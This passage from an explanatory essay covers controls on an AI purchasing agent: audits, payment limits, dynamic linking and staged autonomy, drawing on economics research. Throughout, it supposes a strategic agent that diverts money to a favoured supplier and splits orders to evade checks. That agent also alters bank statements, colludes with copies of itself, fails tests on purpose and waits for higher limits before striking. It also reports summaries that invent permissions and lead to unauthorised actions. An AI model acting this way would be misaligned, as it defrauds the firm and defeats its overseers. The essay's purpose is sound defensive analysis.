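American figures show a similar pattern. The IRS's *Tax Gap Projections for Tax Year 2022* (2024), from the US tax authority, gives these rates:

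| Kind of income | Share misreported |
|---|---|
| Third party reports it and withholds tax, as with wages | 1% |
| Third party reports it but doesn't withhold tax, as with interest | 6% |
| Little or no third-party reporting, as with sole traders | 55% |

The rates are net, meaning the IRS subtracts overstated income from understated income before dividing by the true amount. Honest mistakes in both directions would largely cancel out, so a rate of 55 per cent means that people understate far more income than they overstate. The IRS projects that income with little or no third-party reporting accounts for 179 billion dollars of unpaid tax for 2022, compared with 9 billion for wages.

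These rates come from audits of returns for 2014 to 2016, and the projections assume that people's behaviour hasn't changed since. An update was due in autumn 2025, but the 2022 figures were still the latest in mid-November 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Delayed IRS Tax Gap Update Leaves $606 Billion Estimate as Latest* (2026). The IRS also adjusts for evasion that its auditors missed. Johnson wants better measurement of that missed evasion in *Delayed IRS Tax Gap Estimates Could Obscure Policy And Staffing Impacts*.

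Neither country assigned the kind of reporting at random. Sole traders differ from employees in other ways, and their income is harder to calculate because they have to subtract their costs. So third-party reporting probably doesn't explain the whole gap between 1 and 55 per cent, although a gap that large is hard to explain without it.

The purchasing agent's monthly report resembles the sole trader's tax return, and the bank statement resembles the employer's report of wages. A supplier's invoice fits the comparison less well. An employer has no reason to understate wages, because it usually deducts them from its own taxable profit, but a supplier that the agent favours gains from every overpriced order.

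### Auditors paid by the plants they audit

An auditor isn't independent if the party he audits can choose and pay him. In the Indian state of Gujarat, industrial plants that may pollute heavily have to submit an environmental audit every year, and each plant hires its own auditor. Audit teams needed a new certificate every two years, a firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row, and an auditor who filed inaccurate reports could lose his certification. Even so, plants often paid less for an audit than it cost to take the measurements, so some auditors presumably never took them.

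*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment with all 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions. Half the plants kept the old system, while the other half received a randomly assigned auditor, whom a central pool paid a flat fee high enough to cover the measurements. An independent agency repeated a random fifth of each auditor's readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks. At the start of the second year, the auditors learned that their pay would also depend on how accurate their readings were.

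Under the old system, 29 per cent of readings were falsely reported as below the legal limit, many of them only just below it. The Czech contracts also clustered just below a threshold, probably for the same reason, which is that figures just inside a limit attract little attention. Under the new system, such false readings were 80 per cent less likely.

Some auditors worked under both systems at once and reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement can't come only from replacing bad auditors with good ones. The plants' average pollution also fell by 0.21 standard deviations, with the largest cuts at the dirtiest plants, which faced the harshest penalties.

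Duflo and colleagues introduced all four changes together, so they can't say how much each one contributed. They have some evidence, although not from a randomized comparison, that linking pay to accuracy helped in the second year. A firm that copies only the random assignment of auditors can't assume it will get an 80 per cent improvement.

An AI agent could also choose a lenient auditor if the firm lets it. If two employees can approve orders and one refuses far fewer than the other, the agent may send all the doubtful requests to the more lenient one. The same risk applies to an automated checker that the agent selects or briefs. The firm's purchasing software should assign the reviewer, and somebody should occasionally repeat a review from scratch.

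### When a check is worth its cost

The manager can't verify every order, and economists have worked out when she should. Robert Townsend's *Optimal Contracts and Competitive Markets with Costly State Verification* (1979) considers two parties who want to share a gain that only one of them can see. The other must pay for a check to learn its size. Without a check, the payment can't depend on what the informed party reports, because he would report whatever made him pay least. So he pays a fixed amount without a check when the gain is large, and the other party checks when he reports a small one. A loan works in much the same way, since the lender looks into the business only if the borrower says he can't repay.

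The firm could use a similar rule for repairs. Suppose a repair costs between 400 and 1,000 dollars, with every amount equally likely, and only the agent and the repair company know the true cost. The agent favours the company and passes on the highest bill it can. The manager can pay an independent engineer 200 dollars to establish what the repair should have cost.

If she never checks, every bill is 1,000 dollars and she overpays by 300 on average. If she always checks, she spends 200 per repair on engineers. It is cheaper to pay any bill of up to 600 dollars without questions and check every higher one. A third of repairs truly cost less than 600, and on those she overpays by 100 dollars on average. She checks the other two-thirds. The total comes to

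$$\tfrac{1}{3} \times 100 + \tfrac{2}{3} \times 200 \approx 167 \text{ dollars}$$

per repair. She can't do better with a different limit. In this example, the best limit is always the lowest possible cost plus the price of one check, so with a 50-dollar check it would fall to 450 dollars.

The rule works because the agent gains nothing from an inflated bill above the limit once the engineer has found the true cost. It fails if the engineer relies on the agent's description of the repair, or if the company can split one repair across two bills.

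Townsend also showed that checking reports at random can be cheaper than always checking the same ones. But if the manager checks only some of the higher bills, a false one can get through, so the agent must stand to lose something if she finds one.

### Ten orders out of two hundred

Suppose the manager audits a random 5 per cent of orders, or 10 of the 200 in a typical month, by comparing each with the staff request, the bank statement, the goods and an outside quote. A single large diversion has only a 5 per cent chance of being among them. If the agent divides the same amount into 40 orders, the chance that she audits at least one is

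$$1 - (1 - 0.05)^{40} \approx 87\%$$

So splitting, which helps an agent avoid an approval threshold, makes a random audit more likely to find something. The two safeguards work well together because the threshold sends her the large orders and the audit checks some of the small ones.

She can improve on this by drawing dollars instead of orders, a method that auditors call monetary unit sampling. Suppose the firm spends 10,000 dollars in a month. She draws ten of those dollars at random and audits the orders they belong to. If the agent diverted 900 dollars, she finds at least one of the orders involved with probability

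$$1 - (1 - 0.09)^{10} \approx 61\%$$

The figure is the same whether the agent spent the 900 dollars in one order or forty. She should draw from the bank's list of payments, since the agent might have left an order off its own list.

These figures hold only if she recognises every bad order she audits. If she has an even chance of recognising each one, independently of the others, the 87 per cent falls to 64 per cent. It falls to 44 per cent if all 40 orders are of the same kind and there is an even chance that she can't recognise that kind at all. The second case is more realistic for an agent that chooses its orders to look alike.

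### Roads in Java

Even an audit of every project leaves a lot undetected. *Monitoring Corruption* (Olken, 2007) studied 608 Indonesian villages, each about to build a road with public money, typically about 8,800 dollars. Before construction started, Olken told a random group of villages that the government's audit agency would certainly audit their project. The others faced the usual audit chance of about 4 per cent.

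To measure the theft, Olken used evidence that didn't come from the village officials. After each road was finished, his engineers dug out samples to estimate how much sand, rock and gravel it contained. They asked local suppliers about prices and villagers about wages. Olken then compared the estimated cost of each item with what the village reported spending on it. Some material always gets lost during construction, so he also built test roads where he knew nobody had stolen anything, and adjusted his estimates so that those roads showed no missing money.

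The certainty of an audit reduced missing spending by about 8 percentage points, a large effect for an announcement followed by one visit. But almost 20 per cent of spending was still missing in villages that knew the auditors would come. The auditors mostly found procedural faults and seldom found anything that could prove a crime, and prosecutions were rare. Officials had more to fear from the village meeting where the auditors read out their findings.

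The officials also gave more of the project's jobs to their own relatives in villages that were certain to be audited. Olken treats this as suggestive evidence that one form of corruption can replace another. A relative who does the work and draws the normal wage leaves no gap between reported and actual spending. Similarly, if the manager audits prices, the purchasing agent could pay its favoured supplier a normal price for goods nobody needs.

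Olken also tried bringing more villagers into the meetings where officials accounted for the money. Attendance rose by about 40 per cent, but missing spending hardly changed overall. It fell for wages, probably because workers notice when they are underpaid, but not for materials, where nobody in particular loses. This suggests that the technician who asked for the gloves is well placed to check whether the right ones came, but not what they cost.

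### What a penalty has to outweigh

As with any other risky order, an agent holds back from diverting money only if it expects to lose by trying. Here the manager's audits set the chance $p$ that a penalty follows. If $F$ is the penalty and $G$ the gain from escaping, deterrence requires

$$pF > (1-p)G$$

If the agent keeps its gain when caught, the penalty must be even larger, because $pF$ must then exceed all of $G$.

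| Share of orders audited | Audits a month, of 200 orders | Penalty needed, as a multiple of the gain | Average number of bad orders up to the first one caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2 | 99 | 100 |
| 5% | 10 | 19 | 20 |
| 20% | 40 | 4 | 5 |
| 50% | 100 | 1 | 2 |

To deter a single overpayment of 300 dollars at an audit rate of 5 per cent, the penalty would have to be worse for the agent than losing 5,700 dollars. The table assumes that every audit of a bad order finds the problem and leads to the penalty. In the Indonesian villages, the chance of an audit was close to 100 per cent, but the chance of a serious penalty was far lower. If only one audit in ten leads to a penalty, even a firm that audits every order needs a penalty of nine times the gain.

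An AI agent has no money to pay a fine, so it is unclear what $F$ would be. Replacement might matter to an agent that needs to stay in place to pursue its aim, but threatening to replace an agent can backfire, as it did in the tests by Xu and colleagues. An agent with no memory between sessions may also be unable to connect today's order with an audit next month.

A lower score during training is sometimes called a penalty, but it works differently, by changing how the model behaves afterwards. This is useful only if the model learns to avoid bad orders in general, not just the kind that auditors catch.

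A more promising approach is to make the agent's aim harder to achieve. If the agent is steering business towards one supplier, the firm can stop buying from that supplier for a year after a confirmed overcharge. This denies the agent what it was after, even if it doesn't care what happens to itself. However, the firm has to know which supplier the agent favours, and an overcharge may be the supplier's own mistake. The firm could also use a contract that requires the supplier, or the company that provides the agent, to pay back several times the amount of any overcharge. Unlike the agent, both have money to lose.

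### Detection followed by removal

Audits can also limit the manager's losses without deterring the agent. Even if nothing she does can influence the agent beforehand, she can take it out of service when an audit finds a diversion.

Suppose the agent plans 40 orders of 490 dollars each over two months, each overpriced by about 163 dollars. Without audits, the firm would lose about 6,530 dollars. If the manager audits each order on arrival with a probability of 5 per cent, and removes the agent the first time she finds an overpriced one, the average loss falls to about 2,850 dollars. At 20 per cent, it falls to about 820 dollars. These savings come from removing the agent, so they don't depend on its goals or on whether it fears removal.

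Removing the agent does not help against a single large diversion, because the money is gone by the time she discovers the diversion. It also does not help if she replaces the agent with another copy of the same model, which would probably do the same thing.

Removing an agent after one wrong order can be unfair to an honest agent. If an agent places 200 orders a month and gets 2 per cent of them wrong, auditing 5 per cent of its orders would turn up an honest mistake once every five months on average. The firm would keep losing agents that had only misread a unit. The manager could correct ordinary mistakes and remove an agent only when its wrong orders benefited the same supplier more than once, or when it gave a false explanation for one. A strategic agent could go on longer under that standard, because the manager would have to find at least two such orders unless she caught it in a lie.

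### Sellers who help and banks that never wrote

Records from outside the firm can still be false if the people supplying them have a reason to help the agent. Olken describes how suppliers in Indonesia could inflate the prices or quantities on official receipts to pay for kickbacks to officials. Such a receipt can go straight from the seller to the buyer and still be false. Counting the goods exposes an inflated quantity, but detecting an inflated price requires a quote from another seller, which is why Olken's engineers asked several suppliers.

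An agent and a supplier can collude without a secret agreement. The supplier may notice that the agent accepts any price and start charging more. The bank statement will still be accurate and match both the receipt and the goods delivered, so an auditor can detect the problem only by comparing the price with one from an outside source.

Forgery is a different risk, and it has misled professional auditors, who accepted evidence that appeared to come from a bank. In 2003, Bank of America said that someone had forged a document confirming that a subsidiary of Parmalat, an Italian dairy company, had almost 4 billion euros in an account. In 2020, two banks in the Philippines said that documents about money supposedly held there for Wirecard, a German payments company, were false. Wirecard was missing about 1.9 billion euros.

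An agent that handles the firm's correspondence could put the manager in the same position. If the agent downloads a bank statement and attaches it to its report, it could have altered the statement first. She should log in to the bank herself, or have the bank send the statement to an address the agent can't read or write to. To confirm an invoice with a supplier, she should get the supplier's telephone number from somewhere other than the invoice.

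### Notes an agent leaves for itself

Some false records arise without collusion or intent. An agent on a long job runs out of room for its history, so it writes a summary, drops most of the history and continues from the summary. Often no person reads the summary. If it misstates what the manager approved, the agent may later act on the mistake.

Chu (2026), in *When Do Summaries Become Instructions?*, measured how often summaries by small open models invented restrictions or permissions in made-up office and coding tasks. Chu checked each summary against a separate ledger of the actions the agent was allowed to take. On the main set of new tasks, 1.2 per cent of summaries from one model and 2.4 per cent from another contained a restriction that didn't exist. False permissions were rarer, at 0.1 and 1.3 per cent.

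These figures are probably underestimates. Two AI readers confirmed each case, but they read only the summaries that a simple program had flagged. Human readers who checked a sample also found more cases than the AI readers did.

In one example, a person approved renaming a file and withdrew the approval two steps later. The summary recorded the approval with an added condition and left out the withdrawal. Chu restarted the agent from that summary four times, and it renamed the file in two of those runs. When Chu replaced the false sentence with filler, the agent never renamed the file.

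Across two sets of such cases, replacing the false permissions reduced unauthorised actions from 24 to 7 in 120 runs, although Chu chose to combine the sets only after seeing the results. In a later set, the number fell from 17 to 11 in 48 runs. So the false permissions seem to cause some but not all of the unauthorised actions.

Chu's agents had no hidden aim, and their invented restrictions outnumbered their false permissions, so the errors look like ordinary mistakes. Larger models may make fewer of them, but the problem occurs in those models too. Chu cites a report in which OpenAI flagged instructions to hide failures or invent missing data in 2.15 per cent of one model's summaries during training and 0.27 per cent of another's. OpenAI says better grading lowered the rate in later training.

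Chu made invented restrictions less common by replacing the vague line "Some actions need approval" with one explaining where approval requirements come from. On new tasks, the share of summaries with invented restrictions fell from 1.8 to 0.3 per cent. Reminding the agent of its true permissions only sometimes overrode a false approval that Chu had planted in the summary.

The manager doesn't have to rely on the agent's memory of what she approved. Her purchasing software can store each approval with its amount, supplier and expiry date, delete it when she withdraws it, and check every order against that list before paying, so an error in the agent's notes won't lead to a payment she didn't approve.

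## Limits that bind whatever the agent reports

The purchasing software's list of approvals works regardless of what the agent's notes contain, and the office manager can set other limits that work the same way. These limits determine her exposure, which is the most the firm can lose whatever the agent does or says.

Fudenberg and Liang (2025), in *Friend or Foe*, study how much influence to give an AI system when its goals are unknown. In their example, a risky treatment helps 40 per cent of patients. Treating a patient who needs it is worth 1, treating one who doesn't is worth −1, and leaving a patient untreated is worth 0. The designer knows the 40 per cent figure but not which patients need treatment. She gives the AI one fact about each patient, which splits them into groups of 40 and 60 per cent, and asks it how that fact relates to the need for treatment.

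Suppose that, of every 100 patients, the 40 in the smaller group need treatment and the 60 in the larger group don't. A loyal AI reports this, and she treats the right 40. A disloyal AI reports that nobody in the smaller group needs treatment and that two-thirds of the larger group do. Two-thirds of 60 is 40, so the report is consistent with everything she knows. She then treats all 60 patients in the larger group and none of the 40 who need treatment.

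Fudenberg and Liang propose limiting how many patients the AI's report can affect. Suppose only 25 per cent of patients need treatment, and the fact it reports separates 1 per cent of them from the other 99. The designer treats a group only if she believes that at least half of it needs treatment. She would treat the larger group only if at least 49.5 of every 100 patients needed treatment, and she knows that only 25 do. So a false report can lead her to mistreat at most 1 per cent of patients.

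The limit also constrains a loyal AI, which can now point out at most 1 of the 25 patients who need help. Loosening it so that a loyal AI could help one more patient would also let a disloyal AI harm one more. Fudenberg and Liang prove that no better trade-off is possible when fewer than a third or more than two-thirds of patients need treatment.

In between, the guarantee is weaker because the AI can choose which group to misrepresent. If half the patients need treatment, it can get either the 1 per cent group or the 99 per cent group treated. If 40 per cent need it, the guarantee holds only while the smaller group is below 20 per cent of patients. At 20 per cent, a false report can make it seem that exactly half of the larger group needs treatment. A designer who treats when the odds are even would then treat 80 patients in every 100, and up to 60 of them wouldn't need it.

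The same applies to an agent that recommends switching suppliers. If the manager knows that the usual supplier is better for three-quarters of orders, an agent that can single out 1 per cent of orders can cause wrong switches on at most 1 per cent. If the usual supplier is better for only half of them, the agent could make a consistent case for switching nearly all of them. The manager also has to get the three-quarters figure from a source other than the agent.

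The designer can sometimes improve on the one-for-one trade-off by choosing facts that may prove a patient needs treatment but can't prove that a patient doesn't. Even the wrong patients then have some chance of benefiting, so a disloyal AI does less harm. If 25 per cent of patients need treatment, some reliance on the AI is worthwhile until the chance that it is disloyal reaches two-thirds, instead of a half.

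In Fudenberg and Liang's model, the AI is either fully loyal or fully hostile, and the designer decides only once. An agent that merely favours one supplier would probably do less damage than the model's worst case.

### What a limit costs when the agent is loyal

For a firm that delegates a share $s$ of its $n$ decisions, exposure is

$$\text{exposure} = n \, s \, \ell_{\max}$$

where $\ell_{\max}$ is the largest possible loss from one decision. Suppose the firm places 200 orders a month, none above 50 dollars, and a loyal agent saves 4 dollars an order compared with the manager's old price list.

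| Share of orders delegated | Exposure a month | Saving if the agent is loyal | Saving given up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | $100 | $8 | $792 |
| 10% | $1,000 | $80 | $720 |
| 50% | $5,000 | $400 | $400 |
| 100% | $10,000 | $800 | $0 |

If a strategic agent would waste the full 50 dollars every time, delegating an order pays on average only if the chance of such an agent is below 4/54, or about 7 per cent. The share doesn't affect this threshold, because it changes gains and losses in the same proportion. Fudenberg and Liang get the same all-or-nothing result for low-need groups, but their threshold is 50 per cent because their gains and losses are equal.

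Delegating only a share of the orders still makes sense for a firm that can't afford to lose 10,000 dollars, or whose manager doesn't trust her estimate of the 7 per cent. The manager can also choose which orders to delegate. If a loyal agent saves 10 dollars on a 50-dollar spare part but only 50 cents on 50 dollars of paper, delegating the parts is worthwhile up to a 17 per cent chance that the agent is strategic, while delegating the paper is worthwhile only up to a 1 per cent chance.

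All of this assumes the agent can't change any of the three factors. But an agent can raise $n$ by splitting its orders, so the firm needs a limit on the total as well as on each order.

### Budgets and lists of payees

A total budget provides that limit if something outside the agent enforces it. Freshfields' *Agentic AI in the payments chain* (2026) describes prepaid "AI wallets", which let an agent pay up to a cap without approval for each transaction. The wallet's balance limits the loss only if the agent can't refill it, so an automatic top-up would remove the limit. The budget also doesn't restrict what the money buys or, as with the three-year software contract, what the agent promises in the firm's name.

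A fixed list of payees limits who can receive money. It stops payments to an invented supplier or a stranger's account, but not overpriced orders from a listed supplier. It can even protect that supplier from cheaper competitors. If a listed supplier sells a workbench for 900 dollars and an unlisted one sells one for 600, a loyal agent can't buy the cheaper workbench until somebody adds its seller to the list.

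The list of approved payees should include account numbers as well as names, since otherwise the agent could enter a listed name with a different account. Banks can catch this by checking that the name matches the account, but firms that automate their payments may not get this check. Under a draft EU regulation from the Council of the EU (2026), banks would have to let business customers opt out of the check on automated channels. A business could also agree with its bank on which results, such as an exact match, let a payment go ahead automatically. A firm with a purchasing agent should keep the check and have someone review every mismatch.

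### Approvals for one amount and one payee

An approval is safer if it covers only the payment the manager saw. EU law calls this dynamic linking, and according to the EBA, the EU's banking authority, it applies when a payer starts a remote electronic payment. *Security Measures for the Application of Strong Customer Authentication*, a chapter of a 2018 EU regulation, requires that the payer be made aware of the amount and the payee, and that the bank accept only an authentication code specific to both. Any change to either makes the code invalid.

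If the manager approves 180 dollars for the glove supplier, the agent can't use her code to pay 1,800 dollars or pay someone else. This would stop the mismatches in *Bank-World* where the agent changed the amount after approval. The rule also protects the information on the payer's screen, so the agent can't show her one payment and send another.

Batch payments get weaker protection. The code must be specific to the total and the payees, but the rule doesn't mention the amount each payee receives. As worded, it might let an agent move 300 dollars from one listed supplier to another without invalidating the code. According to the EBA's *Dynamic linking for batch transactions*, the payer only has to be able to check the list of payees, so a manager who approves a batch of 40 payments may never open the list.

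The law firm Osborne Clarke writes that payments by agents in the EU remain under the ordinary authentication rules, which assume that a human enters a PIN or responds to a notification. Freshfields suggests that the user could authenticate once and give the agent a token limited in time and scope. This is convenient, but a token for any purchase up to 500 dollars protects the business much less than a code that authorizes a 180-dollar payment to one supplier. Ashurst, another law firm, says that authentication is also necessary when an agent sets up a mandate for payments that the merchant will start later. The manager should treat such a mandate as a commitment and count it at the most it could cost.

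Dynamic linking doesn't verify that the purchase is a good one or that the manager approved it for the right reasons. The Paypers' *What PSD3 and PSR change for fraud prevention* (2026) reports on a webinar where Karl Illing, a payments consultant, said that card transactions with strong authentication have about half the fraud rate of those without. But around 70 per cent of fraud in bank transfers now comes from deceiving customers into authorising the payment. An agent that writes misleading requests would deceive the manager in the same way.

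### Two roles and one model

Firms often separate the person who orders from the person who pays. The payer releases money only when an order is on file and the goods have arrived, so neither person can invent a purchase and also pay for it. This limits what one dishonest person can do, but it doesn't protect the firm if both share a dishonest goal.

Suppose any given model has a 2 per cent chance of being strategic. If the firm uses two models whose aims are unrelated, the chance that both are strategic is 0.04 per cent, and even then they might favour different suppliers. If the firm uses copies of one model for both roles, the chance that both are strategic is still 2 per cent, and both copies probably favour the same supplier. They may not need to communicate, since each can work out what it would do in the other's place.

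The firm could reward each agent for reports that agree with the other's. In *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control*, Bergemann, Koh and Morris (2026) show that scoring agents against each other can support almost any outcome if the agents hold distinct beliefs about one another and rewards are free and unlimited. Their proof shows that honesty is an equilibrium under these conditions but doesn't rule out other equilibria. Two copies of an agent could both describe the split workbench as two unrelated purchases and be rewarded because their reports agree.

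Tian (2026), in *Dynamic Mechanism and Information Design in AI-Agent Environments*, adds that such scores may fail to prevent small lies. Under a smooth scoring rule, the penalty for a slight misreport grows with the square of its size, as with overstated confidence, while the gain can grow in direct proportion to its size.

Ordinary software is a better choice for making payments. It can compare the order, the supplier's invoice and the technician's confirmation of delivery, and block payment if they differ. It has no goals that it could share with the agent, but it can't detect that a price is too high unless someone gives it another price for comparison.

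### Delay, escrow and reversal

Some safeguards give the firm time to stop or undo a payment. A delay holds the payment for a few days, escrow leaves the money with a third party until some condition is met, and reversal gets the money back after it has been paid. Each can nearly eliminate a loss, but only if somebody notices the problem in time.

Suppose the firm can recall a payment within seven days, and the manager reads the bank statement on the last day of each month. If bad payments fall on random days, she finds about 7 in 30 of them in time. A strategic agent makes its bad payments on the first of the month, and she finds none of them in time. If the bank sends her an alert every evening, she could catch them all, as long as she recognises them as bad. But if she learns about payments only from the agent, even a seven-week window wouldn't help.

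Escrow has the same weakness when the agent confirms the delivery. If the technician confirms it instead, escrow protects the firm against goods that never arrive, but not against an inflated price. To check the price, the firm could hold payments to a new supplier for three days while a colleague gets an outside quote. The delay would sometimes cause a loyal agent to miss a discount or leave the workshop without a part it needed the next day.

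The time available is getting shorter in some places. According to The Paypers, instant payments made up about 30 per cent of EU bank transfers last year. Fast, repeated payments can make a bank suspicious, but Freshfields points out that an honest agent produces that pattern too. Banks that adjust their systems to allow for agents will need other ways to spot dishonest ones.

The EU is also about to strengthen refund rights. Parliament will vote on 14 December, but most of the rules won't apply until late 2028 or 2029, according to The Paypers' *PSD3 and PSR clear ECON, fraud rules due from late 2028* (2026). A consumer tricked by someone posing as her payment provider would get a full refund if she promptly notified the provider and reported the fraud to the police. She would have to notice the fraud first, and the right wouldn't cover a firm whose own agent overpaid a supplier.

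### Tests that an agent can fail on purpose

The safeguards so far reduce harm without changing what the agent wants to do. Economists have also tried to design rules under which the agent does best by behaving well. Bergemann and colleagues require that the agent gain by honestly reporting what it wants and can do, and then by doing what the rules prescribe. The rules must also deter it from combining a false report with disobedience.

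In this model, an agent can hide a capability by failing a test on purpose, but it can't pass a test that is beyond its ability. How useful this limit is depends on whether stronger agents are more or less biased.

Suppose again that the workshop needs between 0 and 1,000 dollars of supplies, with every amount equally likely. The agent knows the need and spends a fixed amount $b$ more than that, up to any cap. If the manager's loss grows with the square of the difference between spending and need, the best cap is $1{,}000 - b$ for any $b$ up to 500. That is 900 dollars for an agent that overspends by 100, and 600 dollars for one that overspends by 400.

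If the strong agent is the less biased one, she can give it the 900-dollar cap when it passes a hard test. The weak agent would like that cap too but can't pass. If the strong agent is the more biased one, she would like to give it the tighter cap, but it can fail the test and get the looser one. The test is then useless, and she should give both the same cap. If the two are equally likely and both can place orders that large, the best common cap is

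$$1{,}000 - \sqrt{\frac{100^2 + 400^2}{2}} \approx 708 \text{ dollars}$$

Nobody knows which case applies to current agents. A manager can at least avoid treating a poor test result as a reason to give an agent more freedom.

In one of Tian's examples, a higher score reduces an agent's chance of deployment, so the agent scores below its true ability. The shortfall is the product of three numbers: the present value the agent places on deployment, the chance that the score reaches the decision-maker, and how much each point lowers the chance of deployment. Suppose the agent's ability is 0.8, it values deployment at 0.5, and each point lowers the chance by 0.4. The agent scores 0.6 if the score always reaches the decision-maker, 0.7 if it does so half the time, and 0.8 if nobody uses the result. An agent that takes part in the red-team exercise has the same reason to underperform if it expects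 tighter limits for every gap it finds.

In Bergemann and colleagues' most hopeful results, even a weak and biased monitor could get a stronger agent to act exactly as the principal wants, if the monitor can observe the agent's bias and choose the agent's rewards from a well-designed set. A firm that rents an agent can't observe its bias or set its rewards, but it can set permissions. The part of the theory that deals with permissions also needs the fewest assumptions about what the agent cares about.

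### Raising the limits in stages

A manager who gives her agent a small budget and raises it after each good quarter is using staged autonomy. Early mistakes cost little, and she learns how reliable the agent is. In Tian's model, a principal gives an agent less control at the start partly because the agent knows more about itself than she does. This reduction in control is multiplied at each stage by $\rho$, which measures how much of the agent's private characteristics carries over to the next stage. With $\rho = 0.8$, the reduction is about a third of its original size by the sixth stage.

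But the reduction shrinks because what the agent privately knew at the start becomes less relevant, not because the agent has behaved well. If the characteristics it knew about never changed, $\rho$ would be 1 and the reduction would stay the same. A hidden preference for one supplier might never change, so the model gives little support for trusting an agent simply because time has passed. The model also contains a second reduction, which need not shrink, for agents that the principal can't reward or penalise enough to make them obey.

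Rising limits also give a strategic agent, like the one with 300 clean tasks, a reason to wait. Suppose the firm doubles the limit at each review, from 500 dollars to 8,000, and the agent can take the full limit once before the manager removes it. The agent can expect to take more by waiting for the next review if it thinks it has more than a 50 per cent chance of still being in use then. If it thinks so at every review, it waits until the limit is 8,000 dollars.

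Smaller steps would change this. If the limit rises by 10 per cent at each review, and there is a 15 per cent chance that the firm replaces the agent for some other reason before the next one, waiting is worth only 0.85 × 1.1, or about 94 per cent of acting now. The agent takes the 500 dollars, and the firm finds out after losing only that amount. But the firm would need 30 reviews to get from 500 dollars to 8,000, and an agent that expects to stay for years would still wait. So the manager should never set a final limit that she couldn't afford to lose, however many stages come before it.

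### The case for delegating more

Strict limits reduce savings, and most agents may not warrant them. At a 1 per cent share, the firm in the table gives up 792 of the 800 dollars that a loyal agent would save. People also often delegate to others who are not fully loyal, such as financial advisers who charge more than their clients would like.

*A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (Herrmann, Qian and colleagues, 2025) proves that it is rational for a principal to be willing to hand over every possible decision only if the agent's values are almost exactly her own. Handing over particular kinds of decision requires much less agreement in values, because the agent's better information or options can make up for a difference in aims.

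In one example, Alice can open a box that contains −5, 3 or 8 dollars with equal probability. If she opens it, she gains 2 dollars on average. Bob knows one value that isn't in the box. If he shared her aims, delegating to him would earn her about 2.33 dollars. But he values an open box at either 4 dollars more than she does or 3 dollars less, so delegating to him earns her about 1.92 dollars. His misalignment costs her 42 cents, more than the 33 cents his information is worth to her, so she should decide for herself.

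In another example, Bob has the same aims as Alice but access to more boxes. Her boxes are worth 67 cents each on average, and his are worth $1.90. She would benefit from delegating even if he kept a dollar for himself. A purchasing agent that can search hundreds of suppliers has a similar advantage over a manager with four catalogues.

A third example is less convincing. Alice pays a cautious Bob 50 dollars to decide whether to open a box that could contain −400 dollars. Herrmann and colleagues' scoring method favours delegation, but Bob's choices earn Alice only about 23 dollars before the fee. She would be better off leaving the box shut, although delegation would be worthwhile if the fee were low enough.

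All these calculations use averages, so they need a probability for each kind of agent. The manager can partly learn these probabilities by trial and error, and Herrmann and colleagues' early simulations of such learning went well. They add that trial and error helps less as the stakes rise. Experimenting is practical for someone who can place 200 small orders but not for someone signing one large contract.

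They also mention a case in which the agent's aims hardly matter. If the agent's worst option is better for the principal than her best option without the agent, she gains by delegating even to an agent that wants to harm her. The firm can get closer to this case by choosing the agent's options itself. Suppose it negotiates fixed prices of 600, 620 and 640 dollars for the workbench with three suppliers, and the agent can pick only among them. A loyal agent can still choose whoever delivers soonest, and a strategic one can make the firm overpay by at most 40 dollars instead of 300. The technician decides whether the workshop needs a workbench at all, and sends the request straight to the purchasing software.
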